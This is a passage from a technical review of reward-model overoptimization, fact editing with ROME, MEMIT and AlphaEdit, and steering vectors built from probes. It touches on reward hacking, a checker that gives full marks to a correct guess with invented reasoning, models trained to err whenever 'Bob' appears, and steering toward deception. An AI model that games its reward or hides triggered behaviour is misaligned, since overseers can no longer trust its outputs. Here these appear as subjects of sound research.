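Suppose five reward models all give response A a score of 2. Four of them give response B a score of 4, and the fifth gives it −1. B has the higher average, 3, but its variance is 5. With w = 1, B's pessimistic score is 0.5, so A ranks higher. With w = 5, B's score is 2.5, so B ranks higher. With w = 0.1, the formula gives B a score of −22, far below the lowest of the five scores. The normal approximation is therefore unsafe when w is small. With only five models, the estimate of the variance is typically off by about 70%.

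Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, and the rule is only as good as the estimate of s². According to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), earlier pessimistic methods have strong guarantees, but their usual way of estimating uncertainty offers little guidance for modern language models.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, need only one reward model. Because training favours responses that score above the average for their prompt, they treat errors that put a response on the wrong side of that average as the most damaging. The last layer of a reward model usually computes the score as a weighted sum of features. Ono and colleagues calculate how much those weights would have to change to move a response to the other side:

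Δ = |score − average score| / (distance of the response's features from their average)

The method multiplies each response's effect on training by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is a small constant. For example, suppose two responses both score 0.5 above average, but the first is at a feature distance of 1 and the second is at a distance of 5. Then Δ is 0.5/1 = 0.5 for the first and 0.5/5 = 0.1 for the second. With ε = 0.05, the first keeps 90% of its effect and the second keeps 50%.

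In tests on summarization and general instructions, this method had a higher win rate in most cases, as judged by a gold model, than alternatives that included an ensemble with a penalty for disagreement. Because the method varies only the last layer's weights, it can't detect a problem in the features. If the features don't distinguish a thorough answer from a padded one, no change to those weights will separate them.

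### Retraining on fresh comparisons

Another remedy is to have people judge the optimized policy's responses, retrain the reward model on those judgments, and optimize again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that splitting the distance d equally among k rounds would raise the final gold reward by βd log k compared with a single round. With β = 0.1 and d = 10, four rounds would add about 1.4. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round sum to d.

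Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining over four rounds, collecting comparisons on 1,000 instructions in each round and using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. After a single round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and fell below its starting value. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high KL, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

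Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, possibly because it gave the final model four times as much data. Two other versions kept the dataset the same size, one by using only the latest comparisons and the other by sampling from every round, and both also prevented the collapse. Fresh comparisons therefore help even without a larger dataset. The 2026 law on preference data doesn't cover this benefit, because it assumes that developers choose the pairs without information about the rewards.

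Combining the reward models from different rounds didn't work as well as pooling the data. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores was no better than using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling.

Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, even with a better reward model. A policy that has been trained for too long produces less varied responses, so later training has fewer alternatives to compare.

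These experiments used a policy with only 410 million parameters and a fixed gold model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that repeated rounds of training can also leave a reward model and a policy with the same blind spots. They add that AI judges and automatic checkers are imperfect substitutes too. For example, a program that checks only the final answer to a problem gives full marks to a correct guess with invented reasoning.

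### Collecting comparisons and deciding when to stop

Ordinary responses can be enough to train a reward model that will only rank ordinary responses, but a model that a developer plans to optimize against also needs comparisons between the kinds of responses that optimization will produce. The results of Wolf and colleagues suggest spreading the rating budget over about three rounds, keeping the old comparisons, and restarting from the original policy each time. Within a round, pairs of high-scoring responses are probably the most useful to compare, because optimization has to choose between them.

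Collecting more comparisons of the same kind brings slowly diminishing returns. A developer who suspects that the reward model relies on a feature such as length may do better to collect pairs that differ mainly in that feature, such as an answer and a padded version of it. Such pairs can correct an error that every model in an ensemble shares. New prompts are also likely to help more than extra pairs on old ones, although the experiments on preference data didn't test this separately.

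As in offline design, the predicted score can't show when to stop. A KL limit from another project is also a poor guide, because the point where the gold score peaks depends on the reward model and the search method. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the point of failure in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimization. The successful prediction of best-of-N results up to 60,000 responses is a partial counterexample, but it relied on gold scores for the first 1,000.

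With some true ratings, a developer can estimate the peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes HedgeTune, a method that finds the best strength of search for best-of-N and similar methods, and reports that it does significantly better than standard best-of-N. For reinforcement learning, people can compare responses from successive versions of the policy. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to detect a 55% preference for one version. Detecting a 52% preference as clearly takes about 2,500 comparisons. The developer should keep these ratings out of the reward model's training data so they remain an independent check on the selected policy.

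If the peak is uncertain, stopping early is safer. On the best-of-N curve, stopping at a quarter of the ideal KL keeps 75% of the largest possible gain, while going to four times the ideal loses all of it. On the reinforcement learning curve, stopping at a quarter of the ideal keeps 85% of the gain, and going to four times the ideal keeps 61%.

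## Editing facts by solving for the weights, 2022 onward

Training against a reward model takes thousands of small steps, but researchers can change a single fact stored in a language model by solving for a change to its weights. The best-known method is rank-one model editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues used to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME inverts its surrogate exactly, so the new fact fits the surrogate perfectly, and how well the edit works depends on how closely the surrogate matches the language model.

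### The ROME formula

Each layer of a language model contains a small network with two weight matrices. The first helps turn the hidden state into the key k for a subject. ROME treats the second, W, as a memory, and the layer adds its output Wk to the hidden state. ROME chooses the change Δ to W that gives k the new value v while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

Let r = v − Wk, the change in value that the new fact requires. Let the columns of K be keys sampled from ordinary text, and let C = KKᵀ. The problem is to minimize |ΔK|², the sum of the squared changes to the sampled values, subject to Δk = r. Using a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint, the solution satisfies ΔC = mkᵀ for some vector m, so Δ = mkᵀC⁻¹. The constraint then gives m = r/(kᵀC⁻¹k), and the update is

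Δ = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The factor C⁻¹ moves the change towards directions that are rare in ordinary text. Suppose keys have two entries, C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and k = (1, 1). Then kᵀC⁻¹ = (0.01, 1) and the denominator is 1.01. The edit changes the value of k by exactly r, the value of the key (1, 0), which points in the common direction, by about 1% of r, and the value of (0, 1) by about 99% of r.

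Three parts of this calculation are surrogates. The first is the linear memory. Multiplying by W is linear, but the calculation also depends on the assumptions that one key represents a subject in every sentence and that later layers will turn the new value into the right answer.

The second is C, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text. *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024) gives the sample size as 100,000. The formula gives little protection to keys that are common in computer code or conversation but rare in Wikipedia.

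The third is the pair k and v, which comes from a few prompts. Meng and colleagues have the model write 50 random snippets of 2 to 10 tokens, put each one before the subject, and average the resulting keys. They then search for a value that makes the model give the new answer after such snippets, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "[subject] is a".

They tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts, using three main measures. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one. Generalization is the same share for paraphrased prompts. Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the correct answer is more probable than the new one. On GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, ROME scored 100% on efficacy, 96.4% on generalization and 75.4% on specificity. The unedited model's specificity was 78.1%.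 Fine-tuning one layer on the new fact scored 100%, 87.9% and 40.4% on the same measures.

### Collapse after a single edit

These averages hid some edits that badly damaged the model. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, applied ROME to CounterFact one fact at a time, each on a fresh copy of the model. To detect collapse, they measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. A single edit raised perplexity from between 37 and 68 to above 1,000 in 77 cases for GPT-2 XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama 2 7B. The worst edit to GPT-J reduced its accuracy on a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning from 75% to 52%, close to guessing.

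Fewer than 0.4% of the edits caused a collapse, so these collapses would barely change an average over thousands of edits. The usual check on unrelated facts missed some collapses even when edits were examined individually. One edited GPT-2 XL model had a perplexity of 6,275 but a perfect score on this check, while another with normal perplexity scored zero.

Two groups traced the collapses to ROME's code. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that it used two different keys where the formula has one. If k is the key averaged over random snippets and u is the key from the original prompt alone, the code computed

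Δ = (v − Wu) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹u)

This update still gives u exactly the value v, but it no longer minimizes the disturbance to other keys. The denominator can also be close to zero when u and k differ. In the two-entry example, if u = (1, 0.03), the denominator falls from 1.01 to 0.04, and the edit changes the value of (0, 1) by 25 times as much as it changes the value of u.

In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024), Yang, Sun and colleagues measured the denominators in real edits and repeated the edits that had caused collapse, using the averaged key throughout.

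| Model | Average denominator, normal edits | Average denominator, collapse cases | Perplexity before editing | Highest perplexity, original code | Highest perplexity, one key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 9.60 | 0.04 | 69 | 26,085 | 71 |
| GPT-J | 12.78 | 0.04 | 49 | 25,909 | 52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.63 | 0.01 | 33 | 10,575 | 33 |

In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the collapse cases had a one-word subject at the start of the prompt, as in "Canada is a part of the NATO". The first token can't attend to any earlier tokens, and in these models its key is very different from those of later tokens. This problem doesn't occur in Llama 2 because its software puts a special token before every prompt. The 21 collapse cases in Llama 2 had subjects ending in a full stop, such as "Joe Garagiola Sr.", and Yang and colleagues didn't find out why these failed.

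Using one key prevented the collapses but exposed an error in the surrogate. In the GPT-2 XL cases that had previously caused collapse, the corrected edits succeeded only 5% of the time. The edit was exact for the averaged key, but the test prompts began with the subject and so produced a very different key. When Yang and colleagues put random text before the test prompts, the success rate rose to 100%, but it was only 17% on paraphrases.

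### Damage that builds up

Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 edits to GPT-J one after another, keeping each change. They scored the result by the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity. The original code scored 57.5 and the corrected code 80.2. A score near 50 is very poor, because a ruined model that favours the old or new answer at random will score about 50% on all three measures.

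Even with the corrected code, specificity was lower after the full sequence of edits (59.5%) than when each edit started from a fresh model (80.6%). The weight changes also grew as editing went on, and performance on other language tasks declined. Gupta and colleagues consider this an inherent limitation of ROME.

The damage can be small over shorter sequences of edits. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, 107 ordinary ROME edits raised Llama 2's perplexity only from 37.3 to 37.5. MEMIT, a later method that can insert thousands of facts at once, raised it to about 100 over the same edits, and the model's accuracy on a set of questions people had typed into a search engine fell from 18.6% to 1.2%. On 107 cases chosen for their difficulty, MEMIT collapsed Llama 2 and GPT-J. GPT-2 XL did not collapse, but only 23 of the edits worked.

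### Letting the edited model answer freely

Most of these success rates come from comparing the probabilities of two answers. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that Llama 2 had answered wrongly, used six methods to insert the right answers one at a time, and had the edited models answer the same questions. The edited models were right 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% on the usual tests. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, while one method scored 1.2%.

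Harder questions explain little of the gap, because the average score across methods and models also fell, from 96.5% to 55.7%, when Yang and colleagues applied the same realistic test to CounterFact.

They then changed the test conditions one at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama 3 8B. The usual test feeds the model each correct token before it predicts the next one. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model receives "Horacio" even if it would have started with another name. The test also cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer and gives credit for each matching token. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

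| Test conditions | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Add instructions before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Let the model generate its own answer | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| Judge the answer as a whole | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

For all three methods, success fell most when the model had to end its own answer. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another gave the correct date for April Fools' Day, then added that it ended at noon on 2 April. So some of the drop came from edited models that had stored the fact but did not stop after giving it. The formula sets the value for one key and does not account for what the model writes after the answer.

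Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits in sequence on three models. After edits with MEMIT or the corrected version of ROME, no model answered more than 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. With fine-tuning, the models answered 23% to 53% correctly, but their answers to unrelated questions were severely damaged. Inserting all 1,000 facts in one batch helped MEMIT, though its success rate was still below 30%.

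These results look much worse than the 97.9% efficacy that corrected ROME achieved after 5,000 edits to GPT-J, but the models, facts and standard for success were different. Efficacy only requires the new answer to be more probable than one particular old answer, even if the model would write neither.

### Exact and relaxed edits

ROME's equality constraint is an obvious suspect, because hitting an estimated target exactly can amplify errors. MEMIT relaxes the constraint. If the columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts and those of V₁ are their values, MEMIT minimizes

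λ|ΔK|² + |(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁|²

where λ is the weight on preserving other knowledge. For a single fact, the solution is

Δ = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (λ + kᵀC⁻¹k)

This is ROME's formula with λ added to the denominator, so the edit has the same direction but is smaller. The shrinkage is the same as in ridge regularization, and it matters most when ROME's denominator is small.

Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, compared ROME and MEMIT on 1,000 single edits. MEMIT normally spreads its changes over several layers, so for a fair comparison they restricted both methods to one layer. The combined scores for ROME and MEMIT were 89.6 and 89.5 on GPT-2 XL, 92.3 for both on GPT-J, and 91.7 and 90.9 on Llama 2. On Llama 2, MEMIT raised the probability of the new answer less on paraphrases but had slightly higher specificity, as expected from a smaller edit.

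They then extended the equality constraint to batches, in a method called EMMET. Its formula is

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)(K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁)⁻¹K₁ᵀC⁻¹

They had hoped that exact edits would damage the rest of the model less, but EMMET and MEMIT performed almost identically in batches of up to 10,000 facts. Both reduced Llama 2's performance on four other language tasks by similar amounts.

However, the version of EMMET they tested wasn't exact. The matrix K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁ was often too close to singular to invert reliably, which can happen when several facts have similar keys, so they added 0.1 to its diagonal. That turns EMMET into MEMIT with λ = 0.1, because

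(K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁ + λI)⁻¹K₁ᵀC⁻¹ = K₁ᵀ(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The batch results therefore show that two settings of λ perform alike, and don't test strict equality. The algebra may also explain why EMMET needed a larger preservation weight than MEMIT to reach the same peak score.

The single edits are a fairer test, and they suggest that exactness is not the main problem. Gupta and colleagues argue that the averaged key only approximates the ideal one, so matching it exactly has little benefit. Relaxing the constraint doesn't correct a wrong key either. For large batches, the need for the extra 0.1 suggests that strict equality would be unstable.

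### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit using causal tracing, their method of scrambling the subject of a sentence and then restoring hidden states. Averaged over many facts, middle layers mattered most for recall, and edits there also generalized best.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, then edited each one at several layers. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, but edits in those layers still worked. The correlation between the tracing result and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers.

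The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. The first figure is probably high largely because of the last layer, since average success was above 96% at every other layer tested. That also left little variation for tracing to explain. But the near-zero correlations within layers don't depend on the last layer, and Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods, models and datasets. They also tried four variants of the editing task, including one designed to match causal tracing closely, and tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

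Causal tracing changes activations rather than weights, so it can correctly show where a model recalls a fact without predicting where an edit will work best. An edit to one layer can override information from another.

### Protecting other knowledge with a null space

ROME and MEMIT discourage changes to the values of sampled keys, while AlphaEdit tries to forbid them. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, use a matrix P that removes any part of an edit that would act on the sampled keys. If PK = 0, then

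(W + ΔP)K = WK

so the values of those keys stay the same however large Δ is. The method then finds a Δ that fits the new facts, with penalties on the size of the edit and on changes to facts edited earlier.

Requiring PK = 0 exactly would usually rule out any edit, because a key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 entries and the 100,000 sampled keys normally span every direction. ROME depends on this, since C would otherwise have no inverse. To leave room for edits, Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in KKᵀ, which measures how strongly the sampled keys use it, is at most 0.01. This protects the sampled keys only approximately and does not guarantee protection for keys outside the sample.

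They made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 on three models.

| Model | Specificity before editing | MEMIT efficacy | MEMIT specificity | AlphaEdit efficacy | AlphaEdit specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 89.5% | 65.7% | 51.6% | 98.9% | 67.9% |
| GPT-J | 83.1% | 98.6% | 63.6% | 99.8% | 75.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 78.5% | 94.7% | 60.5% | 99.5% | 66.4% |

AlphaEdit did better on every measure in the table, by a wide margin on Llama 3. It also kept Llama 3's scores on six general language tasks near their original level after 3,000 edits, while MEMIT's were close to zero. But its edits still lowered specificity by 8 to 22 percentage points. Prompts about similar subjects probably have keys close to the edited ones, so they are the hardest to protect.

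Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit**"*, confirmed the efficacy, generalization and specificity results at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, all three measures were between 46% and 52% on all four models they tested, which is about chance level. At 10,000, two models were still at that level, but efficacy had risen to 69% on Llama 3 8B and 98% on GPT-J. Further editing seems unlikely to repair a ruined model, and GPT-J's scores on general tasks never collapsed. The result at 5,000 may therefore be partly an error in the test, and Suresh and Hariharan leave that possibility open for GPT-J.

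The damage to Llama 3 8B is clearer because it shows up on several tests. By 10,000 edits, its score on a broad knowledge test had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1, and its score on yes-or-no reading questions from above 0.8 to below 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, it also became much worse at refusing unsafe requests while still answering harmless ones.

AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5-3B, with an efficacy of 99.8%, but failed on Gemma 2 2B, with 45%. Gemma 2 rescales the output of the edited network before adding it to the hidden state, so a change to the weights may not have the effect that the linear calculation assumes. The method's apparent failure on Phi-3 is weak evidence about AlphaEdit, because that model scored close to chance before any edits.

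The edited models often wrote incoherent text, even where their probability scores were good. Suresh and Hariharan found a likely fault in the text-generation code. Replacing that code seemed to fix the unedited models but not the edited ones. The researchers couldn't tell whether the remaining problem came from the software or the edits.

### What to constrain and measure

The easiest safeguard is to check the size of Δ before applying it. The edits that caused collapse had unusually large weight changes, so a designer can compare each new edit with ordinary ones and reject the outliers. The formula should use the same key throughout, and that key should come from prompts like those people will use, including some that begin with the subject. A preservation weight like MEMIT's also limits the edit when the denominator is small.

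The sample of protected keys should cover more than Wikipedia. If the model has to hold conversations, write code and refuse dangerous requests, the sample should include text of each kind, along with facts about similar subjects. A larger sample leaves less room for edits, so the designer may have to make fewer. Trying edits at several layers on a separate set of facts is a better way to choose a layer than relying on causal tracing.

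The main test of an edit should be to ask the question in several ways, let the model answer until it stops, and judge the whole answer. Measuring perplexity after each edit, on as few as 50 ordinary sentences, can also reveal a collapse. A threshold of 1,000 is too high for routine use, because Llama 2 had lost nearly all its ability to answer search-engine questions at a perplexity of about 100. The designer should instead investigate any clear rise from the starting value.

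In a long sequence of edits, the designer also needs to retest earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues made 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 in five batches, success on the first batch fell sharply as they added the others. General abilities and refusals take longer to test, so a designer might check them every few hundred edits and save a copy of the weights each time. If a check fails, the designer can return to the last copy that passed and apply the later edits in smaller groups to find which ones caused the failure.

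## Turning probes into steering vectors, 2023 onward

Steering vectors change a model's activations rather than its weights. Researchers who have trained a probe to detect a concept from those activations can try the probe's weights as a steering vector, moving the activations until the probe's prediction changes. In experiments since 2023, vectors made this way have often changed the model's behaviour much less than the probe predicted.

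### Inverting a probe

A linear probe scores each hidden state h as w · h + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. It converts the score to a probability with 1/(1 + e^−score). To build a probe for truth, a researcher runs a language model on statements labelled true or false, records the hidden states, and fits w and b so that true statements get high probabilities and false statements get low ones.

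Steering along the weights means adding a multiple of w to h. The smallest change that raises the score by c is

cw/|w|²

This inverts the probe exactly, so the score always rises by c. But the model's output depends on its later layers, which may use the hidden state differently from the probe. A probe can also rely on patterns that predict the concept without affecting the output, much as image classifiers rely on faint patterns that people don't notice.

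### Reading a signal and producing it

Neuroscientists had already run into this problem. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) contrasts two uses of brain recordings. Someone building a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate needs accurate readings, while a surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where the activity comes from. Steering a language model is closer to the surgeon's problem, in which a classifier's weights can point to the wrong place.

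Their simplest example has two channels. Channel 1 records a signal plus noise from a source such as a heartbeat, and channel 2 records the same noise alone. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal exactly, so the best readout is (1, −1). But when the signal rises by 1, the channels move by (1, 0), because channel 2 contains no signal.

The smallest change that raises the readout by 1 is (0.5, −0.5). A later component that reads only channel 1 therefore receives half the intended change. The intervention also has the same effect on the channels as raising the signal by 1 and lowering the noise by 0.5, though it was meant to leave the noise unchanged.

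The shortfall can be much larger. If channel 2 picks up the noise at a tenth of its strength, the best readout is (1, −10). The smallest change that raises this readout by 1 moves channel 1 by only about 0.01.

Haufe and colleagues give a formula for converting a readout into the direction the signal produces. For a single readout w, that direction is

Σw / (variance of the readout)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the channels. In the two-channel example, if the signal and noise are independent, Σw is (variance of the signal, 0). The variance of the readout is also the variance of the signal, so the result is (1, 0).

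In another of their examples, two classes differ by 3 on channel 1 and don't differ on channel 2. The noise in the two channels is correlated, so the best classifier uses channel 2 to cancel some of the noise in channel 1, and its weights are proportional to (1, 2). Steering an average member of one class along those weights until it gets the other class's average score changes the channels by (0.6, 1.2). Channel 1 moves only a fifth of the way to the other class's average, while channel 2 moves by about three of its standard deviations, far outside its usual range.

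Both shortfalls depend on c, the cosine of the angle between the readout and the direction the signal produces. The smallest change moves the activations only c² of the intended distance in the signal's direction, which is 1/2 in the first example and 1/5 in the second. One factor of c arises because the steering vector is too short, and the other because it isn't aligned with the signal's direction. Lengthening the vectors to match the real change would raise the fractions to 0.71 and 0.45, but would also increase the unwanted change in channel 2.

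### The difference between class means

With labelled examples, a researcher can estimate the produced direction by subtracting the mean hidden state of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. For a readout fitted by least squares, the formula from Haufe and colleagues gives exactly this direction. Marks and Tegmark prove a similar relation in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) for logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe. With unlimited data and the same covariance Σ within each class, the probe's weights point along Σ⁻¹ times the mean difference.

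In *diff in means*, a post from the research group EleutherAI, Nora Belrose gives another reason to prefer the mean difference. The model may use a concept that only roughly matches the researcher's labels, and nobody knows which direction its later layers use. Belrose assumes that these layers compute some linear readout, β · h + a, and that this readout predicts the labels better than any constant guess. The measure of prediction error must be convex and never increase when a prediction moves towards the correct label, which is true of most standard measures.

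Under these assumptions, adding the mean difference δ always raises the readout. If β · δ were zero or negative, the average readout would be no higher for positive examples than for negative ones. Replacing every readout with its class average can't increase the expected error, because the error measure is convex. Replacing both class averages with the overall average then can't increase it either, because this moves each class's readout towards the correct label or leaves it unchanged. A constant guess would therefore do at least as well as the readout, which the assumptions rule out.

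The mean difference δ is the best additive edit in the worst case, because any direction that isn't a positive multiple of δ can fail. In the two-channel example, a later component might read along the direction (1, 2), which still contains some information about the signal. Adding the probe's change of (0.5, −0.5) lowers that component's reading by 0.5, while adding the mean difference, (1, 0), raises it by 1.

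The theorem guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size, which can be arbitrarily small. It doesn't cover side effects on other concepts, and the guarantee can fail if later layers respond nonlinearly or use a different readout on new prompts. It applies to the true class averages, but researchers have only sample estimates. If β were known, steering along β would have a larger effect for a change of the same size.

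### Tests on truthfulness

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) compared both kinds of vector on LLaMA-7B, an early open language model. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. They trained a probe on the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. The best probe was 83.3% accurate. They then shifted the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes while the model generated its answers.

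The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment". The strength is measured in standard deviations of the activations along each direction. Li and colleagues chose the best strength for each direction separately. The last column shows how much the intervention changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

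| Direction | Best strength | Truthful and informative | KL divergence on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3% | 0.27 |

The probe weights produced about a third of the improvement that the mean difference did. The comparison used the best strength for each direction, so a poor choice of strength is unlikely to explain the gap. But the mean difference disturbed the model more. In a separate comparison, steering with the mean difference scored 43.5%, putting example questions and answers in the prompt scored 49.5%, and using both scored 51.4%.

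Marks and Tegmark tested whether a vector could make a model treat false statements as true, and true statements as false. They computed vectors from one set of statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", and tested them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. They scaled each vector so that, according to its own probe, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. Every vector therefore had the same predicted effect.

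In the next table, 0 means the vector had no effect on the model's answers, and 1 means the model answered as confidently as it did for statements that really were true or false.

| Source of vector | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Probe weights | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
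| Cities and their negations | Probe weights | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Probe weights | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

On the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model, the probe weights had much less effect than predicted, although the probes classified the Spanish statements about as accurately as the mean differences did. Part of the gap comes from scaling the probe vector to match the probe's prediction, which makes it the projection of the mean difference onto the weights and therefore shorter than the mean difference unless the two are parallel. The experiment therefore combines errors in direction and strength. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap mostly disappeared for the vectors computed from true and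 false statements.

The last two rows give a reason to be cautious about mean differences too, because a large effect on one dataset doesn't establish that a vector represents the intended concept. Marks and Tegmark computed those vectors from text unrelated to facts that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. The resulting probes were worse than chance at detecting truth in some datasets, but the mean difference still changed many of the smaller model's answers. The true Spanish statements were also more probable (the correlation was 0.95), so the vector may have changed how plausible a statement seemed to the model.

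In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained models to make systematic errors on mathematics questions whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes could still recover the correct answers from the models' activations. According to the EleutherAI post, mean differences were particularly reliable for reading concepts from activations when the test data differed from the training data.

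### Reversed and uneven effects

In other tests, steering with mean differences was much less reliable on some behaviours than on others. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) reports that Tan and colleagues (2024) couldn't steer many behaviours at any layer or strength. For some concepts, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect.

Belrose's theorem rules out a reversal under its assumptions, so at least one of them must fail in these cases. Tan and colleagues also found that accidental biases contributed substantially to the effect on individual inputs. If most examples of a behaviour begin with "yes", for instance, their average will include a direction that promotes "yes". Adding the vector would then reduce the behaviour on any question where showing it means answering "no". A user can change the sign of a vector that always has the reverse effect,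 but that won't help when the vector works on some inputs and reverses on others.

Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, using mean differences from 200 examples of each. They compared this with prompting the same model to adopt each behaviour. Another language model scored how strongly each behaviour appeared, from 0 to 100.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
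| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They conclude that steering can strengthen a general tendency but is poor at supplying the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. The evidence for this ordering is mixed. When they varied the steering strength, characters and formatting styles peaked highest, while personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner. Public figures were the only category that did worst in both analyses.

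Steering also greatly reduced quality, which average behaviour scores don't show. The average relevance score fell to 44, compared with about 80 for prompting, and the coherence score fell to 49, compared with about 88.

The gap between positive and negative examples didn't predict which behaviours would be easy to steer. Its correlation with steering success was −0.045, and a sample of 50 behaviours is enough to rule out a strong relationship but not a weak one. A probe can separate two classes easily when the gap is large, so the probe's accuracy is unlikely to be a good guide to steering either.

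### Wrong direction or wrong strength

In Bas and Novak's tests, the target behaviour became more pronounced at low or moderate steering strengths, then weakened as the strength increased further. Relevance and coherence fell throughout. Li and colleagues found a similar peak on TruthfulQA, and the model answered "I have no comment" more often at higher strengths. Large shifts probably take the activations far outside the range that later layers normally receive.

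Testing several strengths helps distinguish a bad direction from a bad strength. If a vector works at a moderate strength and ruins the text at a higher one, the direction is usable. If no strength does better than a random vector of the same length, the direction or the layer is probably wrong. Small strengths also help detect a reversed effect, which general damage to the text can hide at higher strengths.

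The best strength also depends on how accurately the researcher has estimated the direction. When Bas and Novak built vectors for a vegan persona, those from smaller datasets worked best at lower strengths, while those from larger datasets still worked at higher strengths. A vector averaged from fewer examples contains more sampling noise, and a higher strength multiplies that noise along with the intended direction. As in Brainard's model of monetary policy, greater uncertainty about an intervention's effect is a reason to intervene less strongly.

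### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compares steering methods on 500 concepts. A judge model rates each response from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept, how relevant it is to the original instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. For example, a fluent response that clearly expresses the concept but is only partly relevant scores 1.5.

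Prompting steered the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models best, followed by fine-tuning. Mean differences were among the best methods for detecting concepts but were not competitive with prompting for steering. The judge's ratings are noisy. In a small check with five people, they correlated with human ratings at 0.58, about as well as different people's ratings correlated with each other.

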